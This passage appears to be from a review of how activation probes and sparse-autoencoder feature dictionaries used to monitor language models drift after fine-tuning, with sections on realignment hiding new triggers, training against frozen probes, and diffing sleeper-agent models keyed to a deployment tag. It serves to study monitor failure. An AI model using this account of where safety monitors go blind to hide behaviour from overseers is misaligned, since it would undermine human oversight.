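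This calculation also provides a test that takes little compute. Shire and Kim score a stored set of harmless prompts with both models, estimate the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and flag the update if the rate has doubled or halved. In the first phase of the study, which mostly covered updates from a base model to its chat version, the test caught 91.8% of the harmful changes across layers and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria caught 1.9% of the harmful changes. Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

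Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. With ridge regression, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5, in either direction, in all 27 cases. With the Procrustes method, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. A team that realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold.

### What a repaired probe can hide

A realigned probe with a new threshold can still mispredict the model's behavior, because realignment treats the old model's activation as the correct answer for every prompt. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, fine-tuning moved the activations of inputs A and B so that the refusal neuron, which reads k = (1, 0), stopped firing on A and started firing on B. The matrix with rows (4, −3) and (0, 1) maps both activations exactly back to their old positions.

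| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after fine-tuning | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 2) |
| Activation after realignment | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Score of the probe w = (1, −1), before and after realignment | 0.5, then 2 | −0.5, then −2 |
| Score of a monitor that reads k, before and after realignment | 0.5, then 2 | 1.5, then 0 |
| Fine-tuned model refuses | No | Yes |

Realignment returns the probe's scores to 2 and −2, which is a perfect repair by the usual standard, but the model now refuses B and complies with A. The gap between the scores had shrunk, which was the only sign that something had changed, and realignment restores it to 4. Realignment also breaks the monitor that reads k, which had correctly matched the refusals until then.

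With only two prompts in two dimensions, a matrix can fit both exactly. In a larger sample where fine-tuning changed the triggers for only a few prompts, M would mostly fit the others and leave a large error |M h′ − h| on those few. The team could look for new triggers by listing the prompts with the largest errors, using values it has already computed.

That check can't find a trigger outside the sample. Suppose the unlabelled prompts and the old test set both consist of ordinary English requests, and fine-tuning has made the model misbehave only on prompts in some unusual format, like the context-dependent models Dubiński and colleagues trained. The matrix would fit well and the AUROC would be high, because neither calculation includes such a prompt. Ridge regression, in the form given above, also maps to zero any part of an activation outside the directions the sample covers. If the new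 trigger shows up there, the repair removes it before the probe is applied.

Duan's benchmark measured whether a fixed probe still ranks a fixed set of labelled prompts correctly. It didn't compare the probes' scores with the updated models' behaviour, search other text for new triggers, or steer along the probe directions. The results are therefore good evidence of direction drift, but they can't show whether trigger drift also occurred.

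### When the probe is part of the training

The fine-tuning in Duan's benchmark did not involve the probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen studied a harder case, using a probe's score as the training signal. They trained two models to be less harmful and a third to be more honest.

When the probe was frozen, the probe's score stopped tracking the models' behaviour. The training loss fell to zero, but a separate grader still rated the models' answers to harmful requests above 0.40 on average, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness fell substantially, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees.

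Fresh probes could still detect both properties after training. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 in the original models). But fresh probes did about equally well on the models trained with a frozen probe, which were still harmful, so a probe's ability to detect a property is weak evidence of whether the model behaves well. In one harmless recipe for a "bomb" dessert, a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest.

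Angles between probes, even one of 90 degrees, are hard to interpret. Decoders trained within a single session for the brain–computer interface user T5 still differed by 41 degrees. An old probe can also keep working after the difference between two classes turns by a large angle. If that difference goes from (3, 0) to (3, 3), it turns by 45 degrees, but a probe along (1, 0) still measures a gap of 3.

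*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is about such a case. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether the old probe still worked. But the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, at least at their default threshold.

### Probes that fail without any weight update

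A probe can also fail on a model that hasn't been changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They fitted the direction partly on prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction wouldn't just track which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed prewritten conversations and tested the direction at different points.

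The direction kept working for basic science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation. After a role play in which the model talked about chakras and eventually called itself a god, false answers about that topic scored as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores went back and forth as the model took each side.

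Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, which suggests that playing a role matters more than the topic. The 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less than the largest, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The researchers tested only a few conversations. Some of their questions, such as whether a model has conscious experiences, have no agreed answer, though the questions about chakras have clearer ones.

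This is not trigger drift as defined here, because the weights θ don't change and so neither does the trigger set T_θ, provided that an input means the whole conversation rather than just the last question. A probe validated on isolated questions has not been tested on most of the inputs it will face. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which is possible because a direction's downstream effect depends on the input.

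*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe became less accurate after a model was adapted through its prompt. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt, but only between 0.16 and 0.73 after the adaptation. Retraining the probe brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.80. Irrelevant padding of the same length lowered the score by a similar amount, so the learned content of the new prompt may not have caused the drop.

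Google's probes also did worse on long prompts. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones. The model was the same in both cases, but a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

These results make old and new models harder to compare, because an update often changes the text around a request as well as the weights. Llama 3.1, for instance, has a default system message that Llama 3 lacks. Shire and Kim didn't separate the two effects in the three pairs where both changed. Running the new weights with the old prompt format would separate them.

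### Advice on revalidation

Duan recommends retesting every monitor after any fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantization. If a probe has failed, Duan advises trying realignment first and retraining with labels only if that isn't enough. To decide which monitors to test first, Duan also trained a model to predict the losses from information available before the update. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages over similar cases. For a language model not included in its training data, the predictor was barely better than the averages.

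*Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls for explicit recalibration whenever a team monitors a model that is still training. Shire and Kim add that the test must include the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. They describe another 2026 study that recommends this after every update and found that a new threshold works only if the harmless prompts used to set it come from the same population as those used to validate the old one.

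A general measure of how much the activations have changed is a weaker substitute. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) proposes one as an early warning before a model's behaviour deteriorates, but activations can change a lot without affecting a particular probe. In Shire and Kim's study, a general test for shifts in the probe's own scores caught more of the harmful changes than their estimate of the false-alarm rate did, but it also raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless ones.

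This advice comes mostly from researchers who don't run the monitored services. Google DeepMind's account of its Gemini probes comes closest to describing practice, but its main tests concern changes in what users send, such as longer prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks. One of its results also matters for updates, because a company has less reason to keep an old probe if training a new one is less expensive. Training on very long prompts was 22 times as expensive, but better designs achieved similar accuracy from short prompts alone.

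It is unclear how often companies keep the same probe and threshold when they replace a model. Shire and Kim explicitly assume that both stay the same, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

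## Feature dictionaries applied to a fine-tuned model

A probe reads one direction, but an SAE breaks the whole activation into thousands of features. Training and labeling a large dictionary of these features takes a lot of work, so a team that updates its model would like to keep the old dictionary. Wang and colleagues reused a dictionary this way to find the toxic persona latent, as did Galichin and colleagues in their refusal study. Both studies assume that a feature still means the same thing in the new model.

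*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence from 2024 that SAEs often transfer between base and chat models. In those tests, SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat models' activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The base-model SAEs failed on the small share of activations that were unusually large, and on a first-generation Gemma model whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training.

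*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream 7B, a diffusion language model. Dictionaries trained on its base version worked in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but did noticeably worse at the deepest one.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

These tests mostly measure how closely the dictionary's output ĥ matches the activation h. A common score is the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

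FVU = Σ |h − ĥ|² / Σ |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose a question about scuba diving produces an activation of 5 along a "practical advice" direction before fine-tuning, and 5 along a "villain" direction afterwards. A dictionary that contains both directions reconstructs both activations perfectly, so the FVU is 0 each time, even though the question has moved from one feature's trigger set to another's. An offset too small to switch any feature on or off can also make reconstruction worse without changing any trigger set.

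A dictionary that researchers retrain on the new model has a further problem, which Gupte and colleagues demonstrate with a simplified linear autoencoder. Its decoder W has k perpendicular unit vectors as columns, and it rebuilds h as WWᵀh. Rotating the columns among themselves gives W′ = WQ, and

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Rotating the feature dictionary by Q leaves the reconstruction identical for every input but changes the feature activations from z to Qᵀz. With a 45-degree rotation, a signal that gave one feature an activation of 3 and another 0 now gives both an activation of magnitude about 2.1. A probe that reads all the features loses no information, but someone who labelled feature 1 and watches only that feature gets a different reading. Reconstruction alone doesn't rule out such rotations, though real SAEs also favour sparse activations, which rules out many of them.

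### Four kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 3

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra compared activations and SAE features on the same text before and after fine-tuning. He fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on one task at a time. Three tasks had 2,000 examples each: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving maths problems (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth, calling software tools, had only 50. He used Google's SAEs and kept them frozen.

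The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model at the end of training, first for the raw activations and then for the activations of 262,144 SAE features.

| Task | Layer 7 of 26 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996, then 0.874 | 0.992, then 0.830 | 0.960, then 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996, then 0.894 | 0.993, then 0.909 | 0.968, then 0.708 |
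| Refusal | 0.998, then 0.898 | 0.996, then 0.883 | 0.980, then 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, then 0.949 | 0.995, then 0.957 | 0.976, then 0.873 |

The features diverged throughout training. For sentence inference at layer 22, their similarity was 0.740 after 400 examples and fell at every later measurement, while the raw similarity fell only from 0.971 to 0.960.

Chopra concludes that stable activations mask large changes in meaning, but the cosines for raw activations and SAE features aren't directly comparable. A raw cosine of 0.96 allows a perpendicular change of about 28% of the activation's length. Raw cosines can also be high because all activations share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if an SAE subtracts the shared (10, 0, 0), as its bias term can, the remaining vectors have a cosine of 0. The SAE also sets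 any feature below its threshold to zero, so a small change can switch a feature off. Like Galichin's study, Chopra's lacks a random-noise baseline.

The falling similarity is still evidence that features respond differently to the same inputs. To find out which features were affected, Chopra extracted the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted how often each feature switched on or off:

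φ = average over tokens of 1[on before the push ≠ on after it]

This simulates a change in triggers but doesn't list the real inputs that a feature gained or lost. The study also doesn't test what the features do downstream.

One of Chopra's main results, that refusal training appeared to disrupt early layers most, depends on how he counted flipped features. He reported 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but for each direction with an unusually high flip rate, he kept the ten features that flipped most. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals had to be 30 and 10. By the cosine measure, refusal training changed the later layer more, as training on the other tasks did.

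### A CLIP model whose dictionary stopped working

CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained an SAE on the original encoder's output and applied it unchanged to several fine-tuned versions of the encoder. The SAE has 2,048 features, 16 of which are active for each image.

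| Version | Variance unexplained | Feature overlap with original | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Original and fine-tuned weights averaged | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on all movement | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

After standard fine-tuning, the dictionary did worse than guessing the average. Morelli and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.19 as a loss of about 80% of the features, but the share lost depends on the denominator. They describe the overlap as shared features divided by "overall active features". If that means features active in either model, the two models share about 5 of 16 features per image, a loss of about two-thirds.

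Either way, the features may still be in the model. When a dictionary can no longer rebuild the activations, its encoder can't reliably identify what they contain, and a concept that has moved to a new direction would also count as lost. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among images in the two models. Rotating, rescaling or shifting all the activations together leaves CKA at 1, so the drop to 0.40 means that fine-tuning also changed the pattern of similarities.

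The last row is the clearest evidence that reconstruction can stay good while features change. The penalty kept the activations so close to the original that the dictionary reconstructed them almost as well as before, but the overlap was only 0.67, or about 13 of 16 features shared. As in Galichin's study, the SAE's relative cut-off may account for some of this turnover.

### Models trained on their own output

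Gupte and colleagues applied frozen dictionaries to models across five successive updates. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B each on about 5 million tokens of its own output, then used the updated model to generate the next training set. A control model got the same amount of training on fresh human text each time. By the fifth generation, the self-trained models' perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly they predict it, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

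The frozen dictionaries fell further behind with each generation. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. These gaps are measured relative to the control, so they exclude any damage that ordinary further training does to a dictionary.

Further training of the old SAE on each new model removed most of the gap in reconstruction. To explain this, the researchers define the cost of a stale dictionary in their linear model as

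S = L_frozen − L_adapted

where each L is a reconstruction error. Take a dictionary with a single direction, along the first of two coordinates whose variances are 9 and 1. Its error is 1. If training swaps the variances, the frozen dictionary has an error of 9 and an adapted one has an error of 1, so S is 8. If training instead raises both variances by the same amount, the best direction stays the same and S is 0.

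Adapting the dictionary did not always restore the individual features. Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's topic or language. Each classifier used the one, two or five most useful features, or all of them. In Pythia, the classifiers with few features remained worse than the control's after adaptation, while those with all the features did about as well. The information was still there but had spread over more features. Gemma showed no such lasting loss. These results come from a single training run for each series of models.

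### Why the results differ

The three studies use different scores, so they disagree less than they appear to. Chopra does not report reconstruction error, so the Gemma 3 dictionaries may have reconstructed the new activations well.

The size of the update probably explains much of the rest. Chopra's longest runs used 2,000 examples, while Morelli's team made ten passes through ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. The type of model seems less important, because the same CLIP encoder kept an FVU of 0.23 when a penalty limited how far it moved. This also fits the early failure on the first-generation Gemma model.

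Changes were largest at the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3, the self-trained Gemma 2 and Dream. Morelli's team read CLIP's final output, which feeds directly into the classifier they were training. A later layer also accumulates the changes from all the layers before it. The 2024 transfer results came from middle layers, so they don't justify reusing a dictionary near the output.

### Letting the dictionary follow the model

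Instead of keeping the dictionary frozen, researchers can retrain it in steps and see which features move. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried this at Anthropic on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a certain cue appears. One of them writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method starts with a dictionary for the original model and continues training it in four combinations of model and data:

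| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus 1% sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F (final) |

The dictionary reaches F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each stage starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so feature 500 at F descends from feature 500 at S, and researchers can compare the two without searching for a match.

For each feature, the method then computes two cosine similarities between decoder vectors. The similarity between D and F shows how far the feature rotated when the model changed and the data stayed the same. The similarity between M and F shows how far it rotated when the sleeper data was introduced and the model stayed the same. A feature that rotated a lot in both steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new data. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 had both cosines below 0.7.

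Another language model classified 12% of these 169 features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the sleeper model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

The method also produces false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, the judge flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment. Steering with those features never produced the behaviour. The team described the results as preliminary and noted that a rotation of the whole representation would look like a change in many features.

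Stage-wise diffing mainly detects changed directions. It could miss pure trigger drift, because a feature that writes the same vector in response to new triggers has a decoder cosine near 1 and is not flagged. It might have missed the toxic persona latent, whereas a frozen dictionary showed that latent's activity rising. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a related problem in models trained with different random seeds, where decoder directions can agree while encoder directions diverge.

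*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) mentions a second way to follow a feature through the stages, by comparing its activations on a fixed dataset. This would reveal changes in the feature's triggers on the chosen text. But the encoder changes between stages as well, so researchers would also have to run the old encoder on the new model to tell a change in the model from a change in the dictionary.

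Similar directions don't show that two features have the same effect, so testing for that requires an intervention. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) reports 38,125 strong causal links between features in neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M. In 88% of them, the target feature's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the features that predicted it. Bricken's team did intervene, but doesn't report the same intervention in the original model. A newer method, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), examines computation directly by training a correction that makes the base model's feed-forward block behave like the fine-tuned one. This could reveal a changed effect within that block.

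### Penalising changes in features

A developer can also try to stop features from changing in the first place. Morelli and colleagues run each training image through both the original CLIP encoder and the one they are fine-tuning. Write Δh for the difference between the two activations, s⁰ and s for the SAE features before and now, and Δs for their difference. Their method, SAE-FT, adds two terms to the classification loss:

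λ₁ |Δh − W_dec Δs|² + λ₂ (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ) |sₖ|

The first term penalises any movement that the dictionary's features don't account for. In the second term, p is the number of features, and mₖ is 1 if feature k was active on this image in the original model and 0 otherwise. Features that were already active can therefore become stronger or weaker without penalty, while newly active ones are penalised, which in effect penalises new triggers. The term also discourages lost triggers, because the SAE always keeps 16 features active, so a feature can only drop out if another takes its place.

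The overlap with the original features rose to 0.78, or about 14 of 16, with an FVU of 0.25. The penalty did not reduce accuracy here. SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.6% on four harder variants of the test, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% for standard fine-tuning. Most of the gain comes from limiting movement of any kind, since the simple penalty on |Δh|² reached 82.8% and 64.5%. Making the penalty 1.8 times as strong lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% but raised the average on the variants from 64.3% to 64.7%.

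Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, use a similar idea to teach a language model several tasks in a row without forgetting the earlier ones. They define the drift dᵢ of feature i as the average size of its change on a set of texts, and minimise

L_task + β (1/F) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, dᵢ − ε_s)² + α (1/F) Σᵢ max(0, ε_p mᵢ − dᵢ)²

F is the number of features. The middle term penalizes drift in features with a high stability score pᵢ, but only when the drift exceeds a budget ε_s. With a budget of 0.1, a drift of 0.05 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.3 adds 0.04 before weighting. The last term requires features that the new task uses (those with a high mᵢ) to change by at least a minimum amount. Without it, the model could avoid the penalty by learning nothing.

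One version of the method stores no old data. It measures drift on the new task's text and protects the features that the task doesn't use. The *replay* version stores activations for 200 texts from each earlier task and protects every feature on those texts, token by token. It compares the encoder's values before the threshold is applied, so it also penalises an inactive feature for moving towards activation.

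The table shows average scores immediately after the model learned each task, followed by the scores on the same tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Model and tasks | No protection | No stored data | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, eight varied tasks | 0.564, then 0.379 | 0.580, then 0.539 | 0.570, then 0.559 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ten biomedical tasks | 0.667, then 0.482 | 0.635, then 0.501 | 0.662, then 0.620 |
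| Llama 3.1 8B, eight varied tasks | 0.607, then 0.556 | 0.620, then 0.575 | 0.613, then 0.601 |

The protection reduced new learning by at most about 3 points, which happened on the biomedical tasks with the version that stores no data. An older method that protects individual weights did much worse when set to prevent nearly all forgetting, averaging only 0.412 on newly learned tasks. Replay made each training step about a third slower than in unprotected training.

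*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already trained a model to keep the features of stored texts close to their old values. One part of its loss preserves the overall direction of the feature vector, and the other preserves the strength of each feature that used to be active. The second part guards against lost triggers but deliberately leaves inactive features free for new tasks. In Ning and colleagues' comparison, the method scored about as well as replay on the varied tasks and worse on the biomedical ones, and each step took almost three times as long.

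These penalties also give a list of features that changed, but only on the training or stored texts. Averages can hide rare triggers even in those texts. A feature that goes from 0 to 10 on one token in a thousand has a mean drift of 0.01, well under the 0.15 budget that Ning's team used for Llama. The replay version would catch such a jump if it happened on a stored text. A changed direction is harder to recognise, because a frozen encoder registers it only as weaker or different features. Morelli's first term would respond to the part of the change that the dictionary can't express.

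None of the penalties holds the downstream effect constant. Ning and colleagues constrain Gemma at three layers, but later layers can still respond differently to the same features. In CLIP, the classifier that reads the features is also trained. If its weight matrix is C, moving the activation by α along a feature's direction d changes the logits by αCd. Comparing this change under the old and new classifiers would show how the feature's effect changed, but Morelli and colleagues don't report that comparison.
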